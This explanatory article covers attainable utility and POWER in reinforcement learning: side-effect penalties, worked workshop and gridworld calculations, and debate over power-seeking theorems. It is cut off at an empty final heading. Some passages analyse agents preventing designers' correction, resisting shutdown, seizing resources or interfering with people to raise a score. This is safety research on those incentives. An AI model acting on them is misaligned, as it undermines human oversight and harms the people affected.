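# Attainable utility over random goals as a measure of retained options

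## Goals as reward functions and the value an agent can attain

Attainable utility is a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. It is the most reward an agent could expect from its present situation if it pursued a given goal as well as possible. For a single goal, it measures how well placed the agent is to reach that goal. Its mean over many randomly drawn goals measures how much the agent could still do if its goal changed. AI safety researchers have used such measures since 2018, mainly to keep agents from doing collateral damage while carrying out an assigned task.

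The underlying problem is older and has nothing particular to do with machines. People want to keep options open for purposes they cannot yet state. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a menu now and will pick a single item from it later. Such a person never ranks a menu below a part of it, and may rank two menus combined above either one alone, even though most of the items will go to waste. Kreps proved that these preferences make sense as those of someone uncertain about their own future tastes. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's value of a menu A as

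V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max u_s(x), with the sum over tastes s and the maximum over items x in A.

For each possible taste s, we find the value of the best item on the menu, multiply it by the taste's weight μ(s), and add up the results. We calculate average attainable utility the same way, with goals in place of tastes and whole courses of action in place of items.

When designers give an artificial agent a task, they also have to specify what it should leave intact. If the task is to carry a box across a room, for example, they have to say that the agent should not break the vase in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that the usual remedy, adding penalties by hand as problems turn up, is tedious and misses every side effect that nobody foresaw. A measure of retained options could help, but only if designers can compute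 it without a full list of what they want preserved, since they cannot write that list.

### A workshop as a Markov decision process

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the example of a robotic factory assistant that might break expensive equipment. A smaller version, set in a workshop with one lathe, makes the definitions easier to follow. The robot starts in the store room and has to bring parts to the loading bay. It can get there in one move through a narrow gap, but it will knock the lathe and break it beyond repair. The long way round takes three moves and harms nothing.

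A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this situation. Each state is a full description of the workshop at one moment, here the robot's position and whether the lathe works. In each state, the robot's actions are the possible moves and the no-op, which means doing nothing. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the present state and action. In the workshop they are all 0 or 1.

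A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. The parts task, for example, becomes the function that gives 1 for every time step the robot spends in the bay and 0 otherwise. (Some authors also assign rewards to actions or whole transitions, which doesn't affect the argument.) A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much reward one step later counts relative to reward now. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) notes that a smaller γ puts more emphasis on immediate reward. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation, in which the agent has a chance of 1 − γ at every step of dropping permanently into a "death" state without reward. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earns 1 per step forever has a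 discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The attainable utility of a state s for a goal R, which textbooks call the optimal value, is then

V_R(s) = max over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

where E denotes the expected value. The Q-function asks the same question one action later. Q_R(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally for R from then on:

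Q_R(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[ V_R(s′) ], where s′ is the next state.

For the parts task, the robot in the store room has an attainable utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which it reaches through the gap. The long way yields only 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that optimizes the stated goal therefore breaks the lathe to gain 1.71 units of reward. The robot is working correctly, but the designers left the lathe out of the reward function, so breaking it doesn't lower the reward.

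Writing goals as reward functions assumes what reinforcement learning calls the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or refuting it. Those conditions exclude incomparable or incommensurable values, as when someone holds that two outcomes cannot be ranked, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that no reward function can express such values. Attainable utility therefore misses any option that matters only to a goal involving them.

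In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) treat reward functions as goals for the sake of the theory, but warn that this can mislead readers about training, where reward may only reinforce whatever computation led to it. The warning matters more for predicting what a trained agent will pursue than for defining attainable utility, where the reward function only determines which sum to maximize.

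### Why one broken machine touches many goals

Once the robot has reached the bay, the lathe may be working or broken. The table below compares the attainable utilities in these two states, with γ = 0.9. Each row is a different goal, a reward function that gives 1 for every step in which the row's condition holds.

| Goal | Lathe works | Lathe broken |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is in the bay | 10 | 10 |
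| Robot is working at the lathe (two moves away) | 8.1 | 0 |
| Robot is sweeping the far corner (three moves away) | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Lathe is broken | 9 | 10 |
| Mean | 8.60 | 6.82 |

Attainable utility is the same in both states for the parts task and for sweeping. For working at the lathe, it falls from 8.1 to 0, as it would for turning table legs, bowls or tool handles if the table listed them separately. The fourth goal is the exact opposite of what a workshop owner wants. Its attainable utility rises when the lathe breaks, but only from 9 to 10, because the robot can always break a working lathe but cannot repair a broken one. Irreversible damage greatly reduces attainable utility for the goals it hurts and raises it only slightly for the goals it serves, so it tends to lower the mean even when the list includes some goals that nobody would endorse.

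Arbitrary goals are useful as probes because the same side effect can hinder many goals at once. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues observe that spilled paint hinders every objective that involves a clean floor, and that damaging equipment makes it harder to produce every kind of widget the equipment could make. The objectives affected include the correct one, whatever it is, so a designer who cannot name it may still protect it by protecting a sample of others.

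The inference works only if attainable utilities for different goals change together, which depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues note that going hiking makes it slower to reach the airport, and that time spent reading their paper can't be spent on woodworking. They ask whether such links hold across a wide range of reward functions. In the workshop they hold because several goals depend on one machine. If the only thing at risk were a photograph on the owner's desk, and one goal in ten thousand involved it, a random sample of goals would most likely include none that did, and losing the photograph would barely change the mean.

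### The 2018 proposal and the specification game

The idea was first proposed as a way to define an "impact measure", a number for how much an agent disturbs the world, which designers can subtract from its reward. Turner's essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) argues against starting from effects on the world, as most earlier attempts did, because an agent penalized for every effect has an incentive to stop its surroundings, including people, from producing any. The essay proposes defining impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. An agent then has an impact when it spends resources on its own goal, because it can no longer use them for other goals, which is an opportunity cost. Turner also intended the measure to count an agent's gains in resources or widely applicable skills, since these make it better at achieving nearly any goal.

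The essay's formal version uses all computable utility functions, so it is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run. By its "no free attainable utility" theorem, an agent cannot change its ability to maximize its own utility function without changing its ability to maximize at least one other. This is a weak guarantee, because the other function could come from anywhere in the set of computable functions, and the theorem doesn't show that it resembles anything people care about.

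The essay's practical suggestions turned out to matter more. In the first small tests, the set of goals contained one goal for each possible board state. For a robot on a factory floor, Turner suggested goals moderately related to the work, such as cleaning and stacking pallets. For advanced agents, Turner conjectured that a random set of goals would be enough, reasoning that the content of the goals hardly matters because success at most of them depends on power.

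A year later, *Conservative Agency* placed the conjecture in a setting that treats specifying a reward function as a game over several rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent computes and follows a policy that optimizes it, and the designers correct the function for the next round based on what went wrong. Turner and colleagues judge the agent by its regret, which is the reward it forgoes over the whole game, as measured by the correct reward function. A robot that goes to the wrong place in round one loses little reward, since the designers redirect it in round two, but if it has broken the lathe by then, part of the correction is futile. To keep regret low, the agent should therefore preserve its ability to optimize a function it has not yet received, and the paper uses the ability to optimize arbitrary functions as a proxy for this. Turner (2022), in the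 dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, still describes this last step as a hope.

The 2019 game was an informal picture. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli made it precise by cutting it down to one correction. A human knows the true reward function, and the agent has only a probability distribution over candidates. At some random time t the human reveals the whole function, and until then the agent has no means of learning more about it. They proved that the agent's expected score splits into two parts: the reward that its behaviour before time t earns on average over the candidates, and the average attainable utility of the state in which the announcement finds it, discounted by γ to the power t. (Their theorem states the second part in terms of POWER, a normalized version of the same average.)

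The workshop shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose the four goals in the table are equally likely, the announcement comes at step three, and the robot waits in the bay once it gets there. If it takes the gap, it arrives at step one with the lathe broken, which satisfies two of the four goals. Before the announcement, it therefore averages 0.5 per step, or about 0.86 in total after discounting. The value after the announcement adds 0.729 × 6.82 = 4.97, for a total of 5.83. If it goes the long way, it gets no reward before step three but 0.729 × 8.60 = 6.27 from then on, so it should go the long way.

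However, it should not always do so. If the designers are more than about 40 per cent sure that bringing parts to the bay is all they want, and consider the other three goals equally likely, the gap has the higher expected score and losing the lathe is acceptable. Keeping options open is valuable only to the extent that the stated goal may be wrong, and its value depends on which other goals the designers take seriously.

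### Describing, penalizing and maximizing

So far, the numbers in the table have mostly served as a description. The robot is more able in the state with a mean of 8.60 than in the one with a mean of 6.82, and an observer can compute these means without influencing the robot's behaviour. The same numbers can also enter the agent's own reward in one of two ways, which people often confuse.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that grew out of the 2018 essay, penalizes an agent when an action raises or lowers its attainable utility for any of a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The method measures the change for each goal separately, so gains for one goal do not cancel losses for another. Between the two columns of the table, the mean falls by 1.78, but the average size of the change is 2.28 because the small gain for the perverse goal is added to the losses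 instead of subtracted from them. A robot under this penalty has reason to leave the lathe alone. It also has reason not to take the keys to the tool cabinet, because having them would increase its attainable utility for many goals at once.

Designers can instead reward the agent for increasing the average, which gives it a reason to take the cabinet keys. Krakovna and colleagues began with a reward of this kind, which credited the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, each defined as reaching some state of the environment. This discourages the agent from breaking things, but it also gives the agent a reason to interfere in events unrelated to its own task. If a person in the room is eating, every future task that involves the food is about to become impossible, so the agent can raise its score by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore changed the reward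 so that it no longer counts tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing.

The delayed-announcement game also leads to maximization. When the human has the same chance p of revealing the true goal at every step, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that the agent does best before the announcement by solving an ordinary MDP. The reward for a state in that MDP is (1 − p) times its average reward over the candidate goals plus p times its average attainable utility. An agent that expects correction soon therefore gives most weight to being able to achieve many of the candidate goals. They warn that this may be a bad idea in some environments, since an agent that shares a world with its designers may prevent them from correcting it. The proof assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the announcement comes, so it doesn't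 cover a robot that can delay the announcement by locking the workshop door.

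## Scoring a state by its average attainable utility

The workshop table averaged over four hand-picked goals. A score for general use needs a probability distribution over goals instead. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view well known in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore average attainable utility over a goal distribution D:

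V_D(s) = E[ V_R(s) ], for a random goal R from D.

As in Kreps's formula, the maximum is inside the average, so the agent uses the best policy for each goal. If every state's reward came from the same distribution and the agent had to commit to one policy before learning the goal, all policies would earn the same on average, and every state would have the same score. With such rewards, states' scores therefore differ only because some states let the agent fit its behaviour to the goal more than others do.

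### From random goals to POWER

The first step in computing the score is to draw a goal. In the simplest distribution, each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the robot can stand in 20 places and the lathe either works or doesn't, the workshop has 40 states, and a goal is a list of 40 random numbers. It might give 0.83 for standing at the window while the lathe works and 0.12 for standing there when the lathe is broken.

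Value iteration, a standard method, can then solve the MDP for this goal. It starts from a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the state's reward plus γ times the value of the best available next state, until the values converge. The final values are the 40 states' attainable utilities for this goal. Repeating this for many goals and averaging each state's values gives an estimate of V_D.

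Turner and colleagues then make two corrections, and call the result POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V_R(s) − R(s) ].

The first correction subtracts the reward of the current state, R(s), which the agent collects whatever it does because it starts in s. When the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, the subtraction lowers each state's average score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. It can change the ranking when goals tend to reward some states more than others. For example, if most goals gave a high reward for standing on a trapdoor, then without the subtraction a robot on the trapdoor would get credit for its position even if it was about to fall.

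The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts POWER on the same scale as the rewards. After the current step, the remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This total is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so V_D usually does too. Multiplying by the factor divides by this total, which turns a sum of rewards into a weighted average reward per step. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER varies continuously with γ, which gives it a definite value even at γ = 1.

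In the workshop, with the four goals equally likely, the mean of 8.60 with a working lathe becomes a POWER of 0.93, and the mean of 6.82 with a broken lathe becomes 0.70. The formula subtracts 0.5 from the mean when the lathe is broken, because the robot in the bay already satisfies two of the four goals, and 0.25 when the lathe works.

Estimating POWER takes fairly few goals. In the dissertation, Turner applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to stray from the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an estimate from n goals is off by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). About 740 goals are therefore enough to come within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, however many states there are. Most of the computation goes into solving the MDP once for each goal, and the work for each solution grows with the number of states and actions.

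### Three small states

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with three states and uniform random rewards. The first is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. In the second, the agent can stay where it is (call this state A) or move to a neighbouring state B and stay there. In the third, the agent can also stay in A or move to B, but from B it must return to A on the next step, so it can visit B at most every other step.

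Suppose γ = 0.9 and the first random goal gives 0.3 to A and 0.8 to B. An agent that starts at A and can choose freely moves to B and stays, so its attainable utility is 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 9 gives 0.8, the reward of the better outcome. An agent that can only alternate then collects alternating rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, a weighted average of 0.563. If A is a terminal state, the agent gets 0.3 forever. The table adds a second goal, under which A is the better state and all three agents do equally well by staying.

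| Goal | Terminal state | Alternation | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0.3, B gives 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.563 | 0.8 |
| A gives 0.7, B gives 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average over all goals (POWER) | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.667 |

The terminal state scores 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward the state has, and the average of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2.

The free choice scores 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. The larger is below x only if both are, which has probability x². The larger number therefore has density 2x, and its mean is the integral of x · 2x from 0 to 1, or 2/3. For the largest of n numbers, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1).

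For the alternating state, the rewards split into two series. At the first, third and fifth steps the agent is free to choose between A and B, so it expects 2/3. At the second, fourth and sixth steps it is in A whichever it chose, so it expects 1/2. Weighting the two series by the discount factor gives

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ),

which is 0.588 at γ = 0.9. Having the use of B every other step is worth about half as much as being able to stay there.

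An agent stuck in a terminal state scores 1/2 in this example because a random goal can reward that state like any other, and the agent then receives the reward forever. In the gridworld experiments in *Conservative Agency*, reaching a terminal state ends the episode, and Turner and colleagues set all the agent's attainable utilities to zero because it can't pursue any auxiliary goal afterwards. An agent that is switched off therefore loses all its attainable utility under their convention, whereas under the first convention an agent with a free choice between two outcomes would fall only from 0.667 to 0.5. Designers who use such a score in an agent's reward have to pick one of the conventions, and their choice affects how strongly the agent will resist or avoid shutdown.

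The value 1/2 is informative only when compared with the scores of other states under the same goal distribution. If rewards ran from −1 to 1, the terminal state would score 0 and the free choice 1/3. Even the ranking of states can change with the distribution.

### Upper and lower limits

Turner and colleagues conclude that the POWER of a state is at most E[ max R ], the expected value of the highest reward in the environment, because no policy can do better than collect that reward at every step. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. With n states and uniform rewards, the limit is n/(n + 1). Turner also proves that no state scores below the average reward when rewards are independent. This average is 1/2 for uniform rewards. For such independent rewards and γ strictly between 0 and 1, a state scores exactly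 the average only if the agent has a single possible future from it.

Each further option therefore adds less than the one before. A second lasting outcome raises POWER by 1/6, but a tenth raises it by only 1/110. When γ is close to 1, a robot that can settle in any of 1,000 states has a POWER of about 0.999. If an accident puts half of them permanently out of reach, its POWER falls to about 0.998. With uniform random rewards and many states, a very large loss of options can therefore barely change the score.

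### Reversible moves and irreversible losses

POWER would be of little use for detecting damage if it jumped every time the robot took a step. Turner and colleagues prove that it can't. If the agent can move from s to s′ in one sure step and back in another, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ)(c − b).

An agent in s′ can always go to s first and then do whatever it would have done there. The detour takes one step, which has weight 1 − γ and gives at least the lowest reward, b. So POWER(s′) is at least (1 − γ)b + γ · POWER(s), and the inequality follows because POWER can't exceed c. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. In the alternating example, A scores 0.588 and B scores 0.579.

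A related result covers longer round trips and applies to each goal separately. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states that the agent can reach from each other, in k₁ steps one way and k₂ steps the other. Let k be the larger number. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1,

|V_R(s) − V_R(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

By the same reasoning, an agent at s′ can return to s in at most k steps and then attain whatever it could have attained from there, so it keeps at least γ^k of the value. At γ = 0.9, the greatest possible difference is 1 for one step, 2.71 for three steps and 6.51 for ten. It approaches 10, the most that any goal can yield, only as k grows without limit.

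The limit can be reached exactly, as with the sweeping goal in the workshop. If the far corner is three moves from the bay in each direction, the attainable utility for sweeping the corner is 10 when the robot is there and 7.29 when it is in the bay, a difference of 2.71. Breaking the lathe, by contrast, lowers the attainable utility for working at it by 8.1. A reversible change could lower a goal's attainable utility that much only if undoing it took at least 16 moves.

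The inequality holds for every goal, including the correct one, so an agent that can return to where it started within k steps has lost no more than this amount of attainable utility for the correct goal. However, Turner and colleagues point out that agents often can't preserve the way back, because the environment itself changes irreversibly. Some tasks also require irreversible steps. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. In such cases a designer needs to know how much attainable utility is lost through an irreversible step, and an average over goals provides a number for that loss.

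At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce utility, so a move can lower POWER only if the agent can't reliably undo it. Turner proves that if an agent can get from s to s′ with certainty, then s′ has at most as much POWER as s. In an environment without chance events, s′ has strictly less exactly when the move makes some worthwhile lasting outcome unreachable. A lasting outcome is a state the agent can stay in or a cycle it can repeat, and it is worthwhile if it is the single best one for at least one goal. If every state can be reached from every other, POWER is the same everywhere. By this measure, a robot that rearranges all the furniture but could put it back has lost nothing, even if putting it back would take a year.

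The theorem applies only when the outcome of each action is certain. When an action could lead to either a good or a bad position, the POWER before the action lies between the two, so an agent can gain POWER by luck. But at γ = 1, no action increases an agent's POWER on average. This conflicts with the everyday idea that people gain power by earning money or learning skills. A reader discussing an essay on POWER by Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, asked whether babies would then have more power than adults, since every decision in a finite life rules something out. Harris accepted the reasoning. With γ below 1, an agent can deliberately raise its score, because money and skills let it reach outcomes sooner even when they don't make new ones possible.

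### How the discount factor sets the horizon

The discount factor determines how close an option must be to count. At γ = 0, only the next step matters. If there are no chance events and rewards are uniformly distributed, a state with n possible next states then scores n/(n + 1), wherever those states lead. The alternating state and the free choice both score 2/3 because each has two possible next states.

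At higher values of γ, what the agent can reach after its next step matters more. Suppose the agent can step from one state into any of three rooms, each of which leads only to the same terminal state. The POWER of that first state is (1 − γ) · 3/4 + γ · 1/2. A state with a free choice between two lasting outcomes scores 2/3 at every γ, so the state with three rooms scores higher only when γ is below 1/3. At γ = 0.9, it scores 0.525, compared with 0.667 for the other state. A designer who chooses a low γ is therefore measuring how many next steps the agent can choose from, and may miss that they all lead to the same place.

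Delay has a similar effect. If the agent must pass through a corridor of m steps before a free choice, Turner's formula for forced moves gives 1/2 + γ^m/6 for uniform rewards. A five-step corridor reduces the choice's contribution to 59 per cent of its undelayed value at γ = 0.9 and to 95 per cent at γ = 0.99.

Harris computed POWER for agents in gridworld mazes, with uniform random rewards for the cells. For an agent with a very low γ, all junctions scored about the same, corridors scored less and dead ends least. When Harris raised γ, the highest scores moved to a few cells near the middle of the maze. Two junctions with the same number of exits show why. The first is at least ten steps from the far corner, while the second is within seven steps of every cell. A short-sighted agent is equally well off at either, but a far-sighted agent does better at the second. The same shift appeared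 in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

These results concern relative scores. In a maze where the agent can always turn back, two neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so the central cells stand out only because Harris compares each score with the highest and lowest at the same γ. Harris's claim that absolute POWER always increases with the planning horizon is correct for mazes in which the agent can stand still in any cell, but not in general. The POWER of the alternating state falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1, because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the steps on which it is forced back into A.

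For penalizing side effects, a high γ is usually better. With a low γ, attainable utilities depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, and Turner and colleagues found in *Conservative Agency* that a penalty for changing these utilities then heavily penalizes ordinary movement.

### Counting reachable states

A simpler way to measure options is to count the states that the agent can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

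max over policies of E[ γ^N ], where N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y.

The reachability of a state y is the attainable utility for a goal that gives a reward of 1 on first arrival at y and no other reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), it is the probability of ever reaching y under the best policy. In an environment without chance events, its average over all y is then the fraction of states that the agent can reach. Relative reachability, a side-effect penalty, is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline.

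The reason for using the average is that the more obvious test, whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, ignores the size of a loss. An agent that breaks one vase fails that test as completely as an agent that breaks a hundred. In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal, and the agent can push it aside or into a corner. Neither push is strictly reversible, because even when the agent can push the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple test therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty. The average penalizes the push into the corner more, because that push makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable. Attainable utility for arbitrary goals also penalizes it more, because it affects every goal that rewards having the box elsewhere.

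Krakovna and colleagues describe attainable utility as a generalization of reachability when each state has one goal that rewards that state alone, and the agent can collect the reward only once per episode. The two measures can differ if the agent can collect the reward repeatedly, as in the worked example. In both the alternating state and the free choice, the agent can reach B in one step, so B's reachability is 0.9 in each. But for a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step in B, attainable utility is 9 with a free choice and only 4.74 when the agent has to alternate. Reachability measures whether and how soon the agent can get to a state, but not whether it can stay there.

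The two measures also differ on large losses. A robot that loses half of 1,000 possible resting places loses half of its reachable states, but with uniform random rewards its POWER falls by only a thousandth, as calculated above. If each goal instead rewarded only one state, POWER would also fall by half. The difference comes entirely from the goals, because an agent can usually find a good substitute for what it has lost unless it wants one particular state.

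### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older, goal-free measure from information theory. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next n actions and the state it observes afterwards, or roughly how much of that later state the agent can determine. In a deterministic environment, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps.

The alternating state and the free choice are equal by this measure too. In both, the agent can be in either of two states after any number of steps, so each scores one bit. At γ = 0.9, however, the alternating state has a POWER of 0.588 and the free choice has a POWER of 0.667.

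Empowerment also depends on the choice of n. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two side rooms and must leave its current location at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in either side room, but after an even number it can only be in the hall. Its empowerment therefore alternates between one bit and zero as n grows, and has no limit. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same problem, and note that POWER always has a limit as γ approaches 1. For the hall, that limit is 7/12.

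Their other objection is that empowerment depends only on the state after n steps, not on what the agent could choose along the way. In a small version of their example, a robot does one of two errands and then stays in one of two rooms permanently. In the first building, each errand leads to its own room. In the second, the robot can pick either room after either errand. In both buildings, the robot can be in either of two states after each step, so empowerment is one bit at every horizon. But only the second building lets the robot combine the errand it prefers with the room it prefers. At γ = 0.9, the robot's POWER is about 0.651 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. At γ = 0.5, the gap widens to 0.617 against 0.667, because the errand then matters as much as the room.

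Turner and colleagues grant that one could repair empowerment, for example by measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states. Turner also conjectures a lower bound on POWER that rises with empowerment, for deterministic environments in which the agent can reach some state and stay there. Empowerment has the advantage of not requiring a goal distribution, but without one it can't give extra weight to the options that are more likely to matter.

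### Options an agent can't find

POWER assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for every goal. Someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, but it would be strange to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows.

Their example is a choice between left and right with an astronomical number of possible actions. If the agent goes left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, going right gives a POWER of 3/4 and going left gives 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions on the right. For this agent, right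 has only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average, so left is better. As the agent learns, its score at the starting point rises from 1/2 (acting at random) to 3/4 (knowing three outcomes), and would reach 5/6 if it knew all five, although the environment hasn't changed.

The distinction matters when the environment is too large to solve exactly. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues use a learned Q-function instead of the optimal one, so their penalty depends on changes in what a trained network predicts. If the network has learned poorly, its predictions can differ from what is attainable.

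## How the choice of goals and states decides the score

Most of the scores so far depend on one goal distribution, in which every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. POWER can be computed for any distribution of bounded rewards, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking of states. In an extreme example from Turner and colleagues, the distribution contains a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 in a certain terminal state and 0 everywhere else. An agent in the terminal state then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, although it can never do anything again. An agent that can move around a whole building but can't reach the terminal state has a POWER of 0.

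The workshop is a milder case. Breaking the lathe lowers attainable utility by 8.1 for the goal of working at it and raises it by 1 for the goal of having it broken. The broken lathe would therefore have the higher mean if the second goal were more than 8.1 times as likely as the first.

### What holds under most relabelings

Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that still hold when the goal distribution changes. They relabel a distribution by keeping its rewards and probabilities but changing which states the rewards belong to. Suppose an environment has a terminal state and two other states, A and B, and the agent can move freely between A and B or stay in either. A goal that rewards only the terminal state can be relabeled to reward only A or only B. Under the original goal, the terminal state has a POWER of 1 and A has a POWER of 0. These values are swapped under the other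 two goals, so A has more POWER than the terminal state under two of the three.

The general theorem compares any two states, s and s′. A state's options are the patterns of future visits that the agent's policies can produce from it, with later visits discounted. State s contains a copy of the options of s′ if swapping the names of some states in pairs can turn every option of s′ that is uniquely best for some goal into an option of s. When this holds, s has more POWER than s′ under at least as many relabelings as s′ has more POWER than s. The result covers every distribution of bounded rewards and every discount factor.

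The proof pairs each relabeling under which s′ scores higher than s with the relabeling obtained by applying the swap to its rewards. Everything that made s′ valuable is now available from s, so the new score of s is at least the old score of s′. Anything s′ offers under the new rewards was available from s under the old ones, so the new score of s′ is at most the old score of s. Therefore s now scores higher than s′. Different relabelings have different partners, so s′ can't score higher than s under more relabelings than s scores higher than s′.

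If all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution, relabeling the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged, so the theorem guarantees that s has at least as much POWER as s′. The terminal state, the alternating state and the free choice therefore keep their order, apart from possible ties, even if the rewards are not uniformly distributed.

For other distributions, the theorem doesn't determine how states rank under the particular distribution a designer uses. A designer who uses the goal that rewards only the terminal state will find that this state has the most POWER, even though that goal is in the minority among its relabelings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives every relabeling equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. Each majority also compares only two states, so the relabelings that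 rank the terminal state below the alternating state may not be the ones that rank the alternating state below the free choice.

### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes the use of this theorem as evidence that advanced AI systems would seek power over people. Thorstad distinguishes two readings of "most". On an internal reading, the theorem describes one agent with fixed beliefs about its rewards. The agent maximizes expected reward given those beliefs, so relabelings that it doesn't believe in don't affect what it does. On an external reading, the theorem concerns agents that designers might easily have built instead. Relabelings would then matter only if small differences in design or training could have scrambled the rewards, and Thorstad finds no argument in the paper that they could.

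Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with a person who meets an old lady at a street crossing. The person could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is best in 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes. But this is no reason to expect one, because the person's upbringing did not assign the values at random. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an agent with a reasonable, even if imperfect, capacity for moral learning.

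Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking. They noted that people do have such information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs its own argument, which counting relabelings can't provide.

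The objection also matters for scoring retained options. A designer who computes POWER chooses the goal distribution and doesn't have to predict what an agent will want. But the score is meant to protect a correct goal that the designer can't specify, and that goal is also one particular reward function. A state that is better under most relabelings of that function may still be worse under the function itself.

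In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers the sceptics using decision trees and the probabilities of final outcomes. Tarsney's "random agent" has utilities drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no assignment of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. If one situation offers all of another's options plus others, such an agent is more likely to choose the situation with more options. This result needs no relabeling, because the larger set of options contains the smaller set itself.

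Whatever the goal, the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any part of that set. Damage that only removes options therefore can't raise average attainable utility under any goal distribution. But Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely, if ever, choose between two sets of possibilities where one contains the other, because most choices close off some possibilities and open up others.

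Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict the choices of all random agents. The proof uses two situations, shown here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, which makes the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility that three types of agent can obtain.

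| Utilities of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Three are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.833 |
| One is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Independent and uniform (average) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither type favours any particular outcome in advance, so symmetry doesn't determine which situation offers more power. With independent uniform utilities, the two situations offer exactly equal power. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power that ignores where the agents' utilities come from will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict choices. POWER ranks every pair of states, and in cases like this one the goal distribution determines the ranking.

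In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers agents with random desires and finds that rationality still biases their choices, for example towards leaving less to chance and preserving their present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but that this tendency does not maximise each option's chance of remaining. An agent might keep many options open while leaving most of them very unlikely to succeed.

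### Seven parking spots

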